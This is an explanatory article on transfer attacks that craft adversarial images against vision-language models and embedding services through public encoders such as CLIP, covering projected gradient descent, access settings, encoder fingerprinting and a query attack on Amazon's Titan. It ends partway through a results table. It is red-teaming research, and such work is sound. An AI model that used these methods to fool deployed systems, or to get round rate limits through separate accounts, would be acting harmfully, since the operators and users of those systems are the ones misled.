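# Transfer attacks through public encoders: adversarial inputs that work without the downstream model's weights

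## Public encoders and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image, sound or other signal that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the alteration on one model and uses it against another. A transfer attack through a public encoder starts from a model with downloadable weights that turns an input such as an image into one or more vectors, called embeddings. Training places the embeddings of inputs with similar meaning close together. Many AI systems pass embeddings to a downstream model, such as a classifier, a search index or a language model. An attacker with no access to the downstream model can still download the encoder, search for an image whose embedding is wrong, and submit that image to the victim system, which includes both the encoder and the downstream model. Success depends heavily on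 whether the victim system uses the same encoder the attacker downloaded or only a similar one.

Much of the recent research concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images.

### One image through a vision-language model

LLaVA, an openly released VLM, is a convenient example. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) and presented an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog to LLaVA-1.5 and asks what is in it.

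The system first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the image is a list of 338,688 numbers. The encoder is a Vision Transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into small square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so P = 14 gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. A linear map turns the 588 numbers in each patch into a vector of length 1,024. The encoder then adds to each vector a learned position embedding for the patch's place in the grid, and puts one extra learned vector at the front of the sequence.

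All 577 vectors then pass through a stack of layers in which every vector can take in information from every other. The layers output 576 patch tokens, one for each square of the image, and one class token, which starts as the extra vector and summarises the whole image. The patch token for the dog's ear also depends on the rest of the picture, so an attacker who changes pixels in one corner can alter tokens everywhere.

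An image classifier of this design works from the class token. VLMs typically use the patch tokens instead, as Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VEAttack*, a study of attacks on the encoder alone. A projector then maps the patch tokens into the language model's input space. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix W, and its output was H = W·Z, where Z is the patch tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, which converts each patch token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the number the language model uses for each text token. The language model receives the 576 converted vectors in one sequence with the vectors for the user's question and generates an answer a word or part of a word at a time.

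Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the pipeline in one line:

y = L(M(f(I)), T)

Here I is the image, f the encoder, M the projector, T the user's text, L the language model and y the answer. The image enters the formula only as an input to f, so the projector and the language model have no other access to it. If the patch tokens describe a cat when the photograph shows a dog, no later stage can use the pixels to correct the error.

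### CLIP and the reuse of encoders

In LLaVA, f is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. OpenAI released the model's weights. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it.

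The training rests on a measure of likeness called cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling either vector doesn't change this value, because it depends only on direction.

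Training by contrast works on batches. With a batch of three photographs and their three captions there are nine possible pairings, of which three are real. Each training step adjusts both encoders so as to raise the cosine similarity of the three real pairs and lower that of the six false ones. In detail, CLIP computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of image i with caption j and applies, for each image, the loss

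−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

which is small only when the true caption scores well above all its rivals. The number τ, which training also adjusts, controls how sharply differences in similarity count. A matching loss runs the other way, from each caption to all the images, and CLIP averages the two. OpenAI's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion pairings.

Because both encoders place their vectors in the same space, CLIP is useful well beyond its training task. To sort photographs into categories, a developer embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each category and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Similarity scores are low even when an image and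 a text match. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured an average score of 0.142 between photographs and unrelated sentences on one version of CLIP, and 0.313 between those sentences and pictures that an image generator had made to illustrate them.

The most obvious reason developers reuse such an encoder is that training one takes so much computation. OpenAI trained the largest Vision Transformer in the CLIP family for 12 days on 256 V100 processors, or roughly 3,000 processor-days, using 400 million image-text pairs. LLaVA-1.5 took about a day on eight A100s, with about 1.2 million training examples. The A100 is faster than the V100, so the gap in computation is smaller than these figures imply, but it is still very wide. Most of the saving comes from not training the encoder. The first stage of LLaVA's training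 updated only the projector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, and the second updated the projector and the language model. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the copy inside LLaVA has the same weights as the copy anyone can download.

The experiments in *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, still use a frozen CLIP encoder at 336 pixels. This is a research system, so it doesn't show what commercial products contain.

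Developers who avoid OpenAI's own CLIP weights may still use a closely related model. Other groups have used CLIP's training method on other collections of images, sometimes with data that CLIP helped select. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that the two billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B, the dataset used to train the open replica OpenCLIP, were first filtered using OpenAI's CLIP.

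### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is the difference δ between the altered image and the original x, so that the victim receives x + δ. For the exercise to mean anything δ has to be small, and researchers usually enforce this with an l-infinity limit, which caps the largest change to any single colour value:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The cap ε is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 338,688 numbers in the LLaVA-1.5 image can change by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Mei and colleagues use budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

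*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard intuition for why such small changes can have a large effect. It uses a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the effect grows with the number of inputs, which is very large for images.

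A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image it behaves enough like a linear model for the same trick to work. The gradient takes the place of the weights: for each colour value it gives the rate at which some chosen quantity rises or falls as that value increases. Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute it with the same procedure that serves for training. Goodfellow and his co-authors took one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the usual method, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

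xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image, and α is the step size. Π is projection, which moves any value outside the budget or the 0 to 255 range to the nearest permitted value. "Ascent" would be a more accurate name than "descent", since the steps increase L. Using only the sign of the gradient makes sense under an l-infinity limit because the limit applies to each colour value separately, so changing one value by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

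A small example uses three colour values, 100, 150 and 250, with a budget of 8, steps of 3 and a gradient of 0.02, −0.50 and 0.10. The gradient's signs are plus, minus and plus, so the first step gives 103, 147 and 253. If the signs stay the same, the second step gives 106, 144 and 256, and projection cuts the last value to the maximum of 255. The third step would give 109, 141 and 258, which projection changes to 108, 142 and 255. Further steps in the same direction change nothing. If the gradient has stayed constant, L has risen by 8 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 = 4.66. Random changes of plus or minus 8 would not have raised L on average, so noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

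The choice of L depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack tries to make the output wrong in any way, and against an encoder L can be the negative of the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the old. A targeted attack tries to make the output match a meaning the attacker chose, so L is the similarity to the embedding of a chosen sentence or picture. Both attacks need only the encoder. When Zhao and colleagues ran the targeted version with PGD on the CLIP model mentioned above, the average similarity between a photograph and an unrelated sentence rose from 0.142 to 0.570, well above the 0.313 for pictures made to match the sentence. Each image took about 0.6 seconds. These scores come from the encoder under attack and don't measure how a downstream model would respond to the images.

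### Transfer between classifiers

Attacking one model through another is about as old an idea as the study of adversarial examples itself. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an image classifier label a range of photographs "ostrich" with changes that were hard to see. To test whether such altered images would also work on other networks, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then computed the smallest changes that made one network misclassify every test image.

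Alterations of that minimal size, just large enough to fool the network they were made for, transferred only modestly. A network with a different layout trained on the same half of the data misclassified 26.2% of the altered images, and one with the same layout trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with about 2% of clean images. When the researchers enlarged the alterations by an average of 40%, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same strength still caused errors on under 3% of images.

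Goodfellow and his co-authors added that different models often give an adversarial input the same wrong label. In a test on images of digits, a deep network and a much simpler classifier chose the same wrong label for 84.6% of the adversarial images that both misclassified. They attributed this to models learning similar weights when trained for the same task.

Papernot and colleagues turned transfer between models into a method of attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) summarises how it works. The attacker sends synthetic inputs to a service, trains a substitute model on the labels it returns, and computes adversarial inputs on the substitute. The method worked against machine-learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. The substitute can be a different type of model from the target, since the survey *Adversarial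 Examples* (2017) reports that Papernot and colleagues saw transfer between neural networks and older techniques such as decision trees. Building the substitute was the laborious part, but an attacker targeting a VLM with a frozen CLIP encoder can skip it by downloading the encoder, which is part of the target model.

The 2016 study by Liu and colleagues used ImageNet photographs instead of digits and distinguished untargeted from targeted attacks, which earlier work had not separated. In tests with five well-known networks and 100 images, untargeted examples computed on one network fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. With targeted examples, the second network gave the attacker's chosen label for only 0 to 4% of the images. When the researchers computed each targeted example against four networks at once, the fifth network, which they had left out of the computation, gave the chosen label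 for 11 to 46% of the images.

They also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and label set they did not know. By their subjective judgement, 18% of the targeted images from the ensemble received labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those from a single network. But the targeted ensemble images were heavily altered, differing from the originals by a root-mean-square average of about 30 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A budget of 8/255 would limit that average to at most 8.

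## What "black-box" means when the encoder is public

In the Clarifai test, the researchers knew nothing about the model behind the service and could only send it images, which makes it a black-box attack in the usual sense. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "grey-box" for cases in between. Attacks on a VLM built on CLIP are hard to classify because the attacker can know every weight in one component and nothing about the others. Researchers have called such attacks white-box, grey-box, black-box and "quasi-black-box", so a paper's label is not a reliable way to tell what its attacker had access to.

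### Five degrees of access

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four settings by the attacker's access to the target encoder. The encoders it studies place images, sounds and text in one space, and the attacker alters an image or a sound until its embedding is close to that of a text the attacker has chosen. The attacker does not have the downstream model in any of the four settings. An attacker who has the weights of the whole system is a fifth case.

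| What the attacker has | What the attacker can work with | Term in Zhang, Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights of the victim system | Gradient of the final answer | None |
| Weights of the victim's encoder only | Gradient of the victim's embedding | White-box |
| Surrogate encoders only | Gradients of other encoders' embeddings | Transfer |
| Query access only | Outputs for inputs of the attacker's choice | Query-based |
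| Surrogate encoders and query access | Both of the above | Hybrid |

With the encoder's weights, the attacker uses PGD to minimise

1 − cos( f(x + δ), e )

where f is the encoder, x the original image, δ the perturbation and e the embedding of the chosen text. With K surrogate encoders g₁ to g_K, the attacker minimises the average of the same quantity over all of them:

(1/K) Σₖ [ 1 − cos( gₖ(x + δ), eₖ ) ]

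Here eₖ is the text's embedding under the k-th surrogate. This adapts the ensemble attack that Liu, Chen and colleagues used on classifiers.

Query access provides no gradient, so Zhang, Jha and colleagues used a random search, which tries a change, queries the target for the new embedding, and keeps the change if the embedding has moved toward the goal. Their hybrid attack runs the same search but starts from an image already optimised on surrogates. Even if that image doesn't fool the target, its embedding may be closer to the goal than the original photograph's.

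How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the service returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes services that return only a label from those that return scores for the top few labels or for all of them. An embedding service returns the whole vector, so a customer can calculate its similarity to any target embedding. A chatbot returns text, from which the attacker has to guess how far the embedding has moved. The attacker gets no feedback in a strict transfer attack, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines as one in which the attacker sends no queries to the target model while making the adversarial input.

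Suya and colleagues also sort attacks by how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data. They treat a downloaded model as an indirect source of such data. Their scheme has no category for a downloaded model that is part of the target, the case that matters most here.

### One kind of access under four labels

Mei and colleagues use "grey-box" for their attack, which needs only the weights of the victim's vision encoder. *PA-Attack* (2026), *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) and *I See Dead People* (2023), an earlier attack on image captioning, use the same term. Zhang, Jha and colleagues call this access white-box, while Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh describe it as black-box access to the language model in *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2023). *AdvCLIP* (2023) uses "quasi-black-box".

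Most of this disagreement is about which object counts as the target. An attacker with only the encoder's weights has full access if the target is the encoder's embedding, some of the target's weights if it is the complete VLM, and none if it is the language model. Each paper's label makes sense for its own target, but the same label can describe different levels of access in different papers.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) also applies "grey-box" to attacks that use encoders other than the victim's as surrogates, whereas NIST lists transfer from a different model among black-box methods. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes grey-box attacks as working on models that share an encoder "architecture". Two encoders can have the same architecture but entirely different weights, so it is unclear from this wording whether the attacker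 has the victim's encoder or only one with the same architecture. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for attacks with partial knowledge of the target, such as access to its vision encoder.

The term "black-box" can be just as loose. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) forbid the attacker to query the target or see its weights, but explicitly allow the surrogate and the target to share components. They attacked more than 20 models through CLIP encoders of two designs, partly to compare targets whose encoder matched the surrogate's architecture with targets whose encoder did not. A reader who knew only that these were black-box transfer attacks might assume that the surrogate and the target shared no weights.

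Comparisons between black-box and grey-box attacks can also mislead when their perturbation budgets differ. *PA-Attack* compares a black-box method with a budget of 16/255 to grey-box methods with a budget of 2/255. The black-box attacker could make changes eight times as large, so the difference in success rates doesn't measure the effect of access alone.

Two terms avoid most of this confusion. In the shared-encoder setting, the attacker optimises against the same public encoder, with the same weights, that the victim system uses. In the surrogate-encoder setting, the attacker optimises against public encoders that stand in for a different or unknown one. LLaVA uses a frozen copy of CLIP, so an attacker who downloads that version of CLIP and optimises against it is in the shared-encoder setting, regardless of what they know about the projector and language model. If an attacker uses CLIP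 as a stand-in for an unknown encoder and the victim turns out to run that exact version, the result is evidence about the shared-encoder setting.

### The two conditions for transfer

Zhang, Bai and colleagues, whose one-line formula for a VLM appeared above, give a definition that covers both settings. Let S be the encoder the attacker optimises against, and let V be the victim, with encoder f_V, projector M_V and language model L_V. For an image I, a question T and a correct answer y, encoder-based transferability is

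𝒯(S → V; I, T, y) = 1 if L_V( M_V( f_V(I + δ) ), T ) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise

The attacker computes δ on S alone. The definition then asks only whether V's answer is wrong.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues derive two necessary conditions from this. The perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change must alter the final answer. If f_V(I + δ) equals f_V(I), the language model receives the same input as it would from the clean image, so the attack fails. The attack also fails if the embedding changes but the model still answers "a dog".

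In the shared-encoder setting, the attacker can run the altered image through the downloaded encoder and check its output before sending anything. This check is reliable as long as the victim resizes and preprocesses the image the same way. Only the effect on the answer remains uncertain, although Mei and colleagues prove that, for a suitable linear projector, a change in the patch tokens must at least reach the language model's input. In the surrogate-encoder setting, the attacker can verify neither the victim encoder's output nor the effect on the answer without queries. According to Zhang, Bai and colleagues, most earlier attacks on VLMs assumed that the victim's encoder was identical or very similar to the attacker's, so their success rates are weak evidence about unrelated encoders.

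An experiment by Zhang, Jha and colleagues shows that a shift in an embedding can be large enough to fool one downstream model but not another. They treated ImageBind, an openly released encoder for images, sound and text, as if they could only query it. Their search raised the average similarity between an altered image and its target text to 0.26, enough to make a classifier that picks the nearest label choose the target 98% of the time. An image generator working from embeddings at that level never produced a picture whose top label was the target. When the researchers let the search run for 100,000 queries per image, similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator produced such a picture 38% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed at 98%.

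The definition is for untargeted attacks, since any answer other than y counts. A targeted version would be stricter, because the answer would have to match the attacker's chosen meaning. The definition also assumes a single correct answer. Image captions don't have one, so for captions Zhang, Bai and colleagues used another VLM to judge whether an attack had worked.

### An encoder fine-tuned after download

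Developers often adapt a downloaded encoder to their own task. If they train only a new layer on top, the encoder's weights don't change and the attack is still in the shared-encoder setting. *AdvCLIP* assumes that developers will leave the encoder unchanged, arguing that retraining CLIP would defeat the purpose of choosing it. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) allows for developers who fine-tune the encoder itself, and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) requires that a successful attack still work after fine-tuning.

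Once fine-tuning has changed the encoder's weights, the attacker's copy of the original is a surrogate, although a closely related one. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) instead groups attackers by whether they hold the encoder the developer started from, and puts a "transfer-based black-box attacker" in a separate class. This reasonably describes an attacker's resources, but holding the original encoder doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer to the fine-tuned model. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that their altered images worked on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, which its developers had fine-tuned from CLIP, but not on the finished version.

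### A vendor that doesn't disclose its encoder

An attacker may be able to identify a service's encoder even if the company keeps its name secret. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, developed a test that needs a list of candidate encoders and ordinary access to the service. For each candidate, they start from random noise and alter it until the candidate gives it nearly the same embedding as a chosen photograph. The two images look nothing alike, and other encoders generally give them different embeddings. They then send both images to the service. If the service treats them as the same thing, it probably uses that candidate.

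They used 10 photographs and 50 noise images per candidate. In tests on image classifiers, a candidate's score ζ was the share of its noise images that received the same label as the photograph they imitated. To decide whether a score stood out, they computed

z = (ζ − mean of all candidates' scores) / (standard deviation of those scores)

and named an encoder only if it was the sole candidate with z above 1.7.

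The test identified the right encoder in 16 of 18 classification services, which the researchers had built from six public encoders and three datasets. In the other two it identified none. Some of the 16 identifications rest on weak evidence, because z measures only how far a candidate stands out from the rest. With six candidates, z cannot exceed 2.04, and a candidate reaches that value whenever the other five have equal, lower scores. In a service that used CLIP to recognise dishes of food, one matching image out of 50 was enough to identify CLIP, because the other candidates had none. When Fu and colleagues removed the right encoder from the list in six tests, the method identified a wrong one in one of them, so the claim in the paper's introduction that this never happens is too strong.

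The test was also run on LLaVA-1.5-13B with seven candidate encoders, all from the CLIP and OpenCLIP families. The 336-pixel version of CLIP that LLaVA contains had a z of 1.88, and the runner-up had 0.62. Another CLIP encoder with the same layout but different weights had −0.37, so the test could distinguish closely related encoders.

Fu and colleagues assumed that the attacker would also have to pay for access to the candidates, and estimated the cost at about $100 per candidate for a million queries. If the candidates are public encoders, the attacker can avoid that cost by computing gradients on downloaded copies. The test can't identify an encoder that isn't on the attacker's list, so it poses little risk to a vendor that trained its own. A vendor that uses a well-known public encoder gets only weak protection from not disclosing which one, since an attacker who identifies it is then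 in the shared-encoder setting.

### An embedding sold through an API

Some companies sell embeddings without releasing the encoder. A customer sends an image and receives a vector. Zhang, Jha and colleagues attacked one such product, Amazon's Titan, whose design and weights were secret. They took photographs from ImageNet, assigned each a random wrong label as its target, and allowed changes of up to 16/255. An attack succeeded if Titan's embedding of the altered photograph was closer to the target label than to any other label.

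| Attack on Titan | Success rate | Average queries per image | Cost per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer from surrogates | 3% | 0 | $0 |
| Queries alone | 30% | 20,919 | $125.51 |
| Surrogates, then queries | 42% | 18,019 | $108.11 |

The surrogates were two OpenCLIP encoders. When the researchers had the target encoder's weights, they succeeded on 100% of images against both ImageBind and AudioCLIP with the same budget. The 3% direct transfer rate to Titan therefore suggests that Titan doesn't contain either surrogate unchanged. The researchers offered two explanations for why starting from surrogates helped. Titan may derive partly from CLIP, or the hybrid method may work between unrelated encoders. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

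The paper reports a small sample of 50 images. At that size, 30% is 15 successes and 42% is 21, a gap that could easily be chance. The 3% figure would be one and a half images, so either that rate comes from a different sample or the stated number is wrong.

The cost estimates, based on Amazon's price at the time of $0.00006 per image, may be too low. Dividing them by the success rates gives about $4.20 per success with queries alone and $2.60 with the hybrid attack. But the search allowed up to 100,000 queries per image. If the 70% of images that failed with queries alone had all reached that limit, the average would have been above 70,000, far more than the reported 20,919. Either the researchers stopped many failed attempts early or the average excludes failures. If it excludes them and each failure used all 100,000 queries, a success with queries alone would have cost about $15, which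 is still cheap for an attacker who needs only one image to work.

Rate limits on a victim system would not necessarily prevent such an attack. The attacker can buy the same Titan embeddings that a search index is built on and send all the queries to Amazon from a separate account, so the operator of the index receives only the finished image.

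## Why the downstream weights are not needed

In the shared-encoder setting, the attacker holds the encoder but lacks the projector and the language model, which together contain most of a VLM's weights. The attack can work anyway if four things are true:

1. The victim system's output depends on the image only through the encoder's output.
2. The attacker can compute the encoder's output and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
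3. A small perturbation can move that output a long way, or bring it close to a point the attacker has chosen.
4. The downstream model gives similar outputs for embeddings that lie close together.

In the two-stage design that Zhang, Jha and colleagues describe, the image affects the output only through the encoder, with e = f(x) and y = g(e), where f is the encoder, e the embedding and g the downstream model. A developer can also build a system with two encoders, y = g(f₁(x), f₂(x)), in which an attacker who controls only f₁(x) leaves f₂(x) correct. If both encoders are public, the attacker can treat them as one large encoder and optimise against both, although the same perturbation budget then has to cover changes to both embeddings. If one is private, the argument no longer covers the whole system.

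*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defence of this kind for image classifiers. A developer would train several classifiers on different public models and let them vote, so an attacker facing three classifiers would have to fool two. Wang and colleagues didn't test the idea, and they cited earlier work in which attackers with full access fooled a group of models by optimising against all of them together.

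Downloading the encoder is enough to compute its output and gradient. The chain rule of calculus shows what the attacker still lacks. If ℓ measures how wrong the final answer is, its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓℓ = Jᵀ ∇ₑℓ

J is the matrix of rates at which each number in the embedding changes with each colour value, and the attacker can compute it from the public encoder. Only ∇ₑℓ, the direction in which changing the embedding increases the loss fastest, depends on the downstream weights. The attacker replaces that direction with one they choose, such as away from the original embedding or toward the embedding of a cat image.

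The attack by Zhao and colleagues described earlier shows that small perturbations can move an embedding. They move it less when the encoder has been trained to resist them.

Any useful downstream model has to treat nearby embeddings of ordinary images alike, since even two photographs of the same dog have different embeddings. This may not hold for embeddings that an attacker has produced, so it has to be tested.

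### Exact and near matches

The simplest case, which Wang and colleagues call their key insight, is a perfect match. Suppose an altered photograph of a dog, x + δ, has exactly the same embedding as a photograph of a cat, c. Then for every downstream model g,

g(f(x + δ)) = g(f(c))

because g receives the same input both times. This is true of a classifier, a search index or a language model of any size, including one that nobody has built yet. If the language model picks its words at random from a list of probabilities, the probabilities are the same, though the wording may vary.

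Attackers can rarely achieve a perfect match within a small budget. For near matches, the relevant property of g is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖

for all embeddings u and v. If the dog's embedding lands within a distance η of the cat's, the two outputs differ by at most Kη. In a classifier, no class score can then differ by more than Kη, so the dog receives the cat's label whenever the cat's top score leads the runner-up by more than 2Kη. With K = 3 and η = 0.1, a lead of more than 0.6 is enough.

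The attacker knows neither K nor the size of the lead, so the bound explains why a closer match helps but can't predict a success rate. It also gives little assurance at the distances that many attacks reach. For embeddings scaled to length 1, distance and cosine similarity are related by

‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

A similarity of 0.995 corresponds to a distance of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' attack reached an average similarity of 0.570, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.93. Attacks can succeed at distances this large because a downstream model may not need a close match. The attack on the ImageBind classifier in the previous section worked at a similarity of only 0.26, because the target label only had to be nearer than any other label.

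An untargeted attack can use the same reasoning. If the dog's embedding lands near a cat's, the answer will probably be about a cat, which is wrong. Wang and colleagues ran their untargeted attacks this way, trying five target images and keeping the altered image that came closest to its target. An attack can instead push the embedding away from where it started, without a target. A Lipschitz bound can't show that this will work, because it limits how much the output can change but doesn't guarantee any change.

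### Attacks on public teacher models

Wang and colleagues studied transfer learning, in which a developer copies most of the layers of a public "teacher" model and trains a "student" for a new task on a small dataset. The layers kept frozen during this training serve as the public encoder. The attacker ran a target image through the teacher, recorded the values at a chosen layer, and altered another image until its values at that layer were as close as possible to the target's. The researchers limited a measure of visible distortion rather than the change to each pixel.

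| Student's task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognising irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Reading traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Identifying flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Success fell as developers retrained more layers, but the tasks also differed in their data and distortion limits, and two of the four used other teachers. The 100% success rate for irises is weak evidence because that student misclassified images after almost any small disturbance.

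Results from another pair of student models suggest that the amount of retraining matters more than the number of layers retrained. Both were classifiers from a tutorial for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that distinguished ants from bees. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time against the model with only its last layer trained and 87.4% against the one with every layer fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues attribute the small difference to a short training run with a low learning rate, which barely changed the weights.

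Attacks on the face recogniser worked 92.6% of the time when they matched the target at the last frozen layer, but at most 1.2% of the time when they matched it at the tenth layer or earlier. In theory, a perfect match at the tenth layer would work just as well, because all later layers would then match too. But early layers respond to lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the picture, so the attacker's errors there were larger.

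Adversarial images that fooled the teacher on its own task fooled the students less than 0.3% of the time. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that also used the teacher's original labels but transferred much better. With a budget of 8/255, it raised a student's error rate on small photographs of animals and vehicles from 22.1% to 66.2%. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues used an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the teacher, whereas the later attack kept pushing the features within a fixed budget. The later student was also fragile, since random noise of the same strength raised its error rate to 44.4%.

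A second experiment in *Headless Horseman* tested how much a classifier's final layer, or head, helps an attacker. One attack used the head of a surrogate network. The other did not use the head and instead moved the image's features away from the average features of the correct class and toward those of other classes. With a budget of 8/255, the victim's accuracy was 11.0% under the first attack and 10.6% under the second. With a budget of 4/255, it was 35.2% and 37.6%. The head therefore added little, but the surrogate and victim were trained separately, so the experiment did not test the shared-encoder setting.

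Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, attacked face recognisers without any picture of the people they recognised. They built images that gave one neuron at the end of the public layers a huge value and kept the others near zero. Suppose the student's new layer has two classes, with weights of 0.03 and 0.02 on that neuron. If the neuron's value is a, the scores are 0.03a and 0.02a, and the student's confidence in the first class is

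1 / (1 + exp(−0.01a))

This is 62% at a = 50 and above 99.99% at a = 1,000. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because almost any difference between them determines the result when a is large enough.

With students that recognised five people, 87.8% of these images produced at least 99% confidence in one of the five. The rate was 85.7% when the student had three new layers instead of one. But the attack depended on neuron values far outside the normal range. The largest value averaged about 24 for ordinary faces and never exceeded 48. When Rezaei and Liu used a target value of 50 instead of 1,000, the attack almost never worked. They also placed no limit on how much the image could change, and the attack could start from a blank image, so their results provide little evidence about small perturbations.

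### What a linear projector preserves

The new layer in these classifiers produces the answer directly. A VLM first passes the embedding through a projector, which could in principle remove the perturbation. The proof by Mei and colleagues mentioned earlier rules this out for a suitable linear projector.

Let W be the projector's matrix and Δzᵢ the change that the attack causes in patch token i. The corresponding vector at the language model's input changes by WΔzᵢ, since any constant that the projector adds cancels out. Every matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation, if "rotation" includes mirror images. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values. Rotations don't alter lengths, so when W has at least as many outputs as inputs and its smallest and largest singular values are σ_min and σ_max,

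σ_min ‖Δzᵢ‖ ≤ ‖WΔzᵢ‖ ≤ σ_max ‖Δzᵢ‖

Squaring these terms, adding them over all patches and taking the square root gives the same result for the whole image:

σ_min ‖ΔZ‖ ≤ ‖WΔZ‖ ≤ σ_max ‖ΔZ‖

ΔZ holds the changes in all the patch tokens, and ‖ΔZ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The left half is Mei and colleagues' Proposition 1, and the right half is a Lipschitz bound with K = σ_max.

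A projector that doubles the first coordinate of a two-dimensional token and halves the second has singular values 2 and 0.5. It turns a shift of (3, 0) into (6, 0) and a shift of (0, 3) into (0, 1.5). Every other shift of length 3 comes out between 1.5 and 6 long. If the attacker brings a token within 0.1 of a target, the projected token is at most 0.2 from the projected target.

With zero in place of the 0.5, the shift (0, 3) becomes (0, 0), and the language model receives exactly the same input as for the clean image. The attacker no longer has a guarantee that pushing a token away from its starting point will have an effect. Most shifts still change the input. For example, (1.8, 2.4), which also has length 3, becomes (3.6, 0). The guarantee for near matches still holds because the largest singular value is still 2, so an error of 0.1 becomes at most 0.2.

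For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mei and colleagues report a smallest singular value of about 0.597, which would preserve at least about 60% of the length of any shift. However, LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer projector, so this figure presumably describes only one of its matrices. Between the layers, the projector applies a non-linear function to each number, and such functions can erase differences. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −3 become identical. Proposition 1 therefore covers the original LLaVA but not LLaVA-1.5. There is still an upper bound on how much two layers can stretch a shift, which is the product of the two matrices' largest singular values and the most that the non-linear function can stretch a difference.

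The lower bound also fails when the projector compresses its input. A linear projector that reduces 1,024 numbers to 256 must send at least 768 independent directions to zero. This is true even if software lists 256 positive singular values for the matrix, because the list omits the lost directions. An attacker without the projector's weights can't tell which directions it discards. But ordinary training gives a developer no reason to discard the directions that distinguish a dog from a cat, so a perturbation that changes the apparent content of the image is likely to survive.

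### Captioning with only the encoder under attack

Mei and colleagues' VEAttack uses PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch tokens. It needs neither the user's question nor a correct answer. They tested it on photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

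| VLM | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 79.7 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
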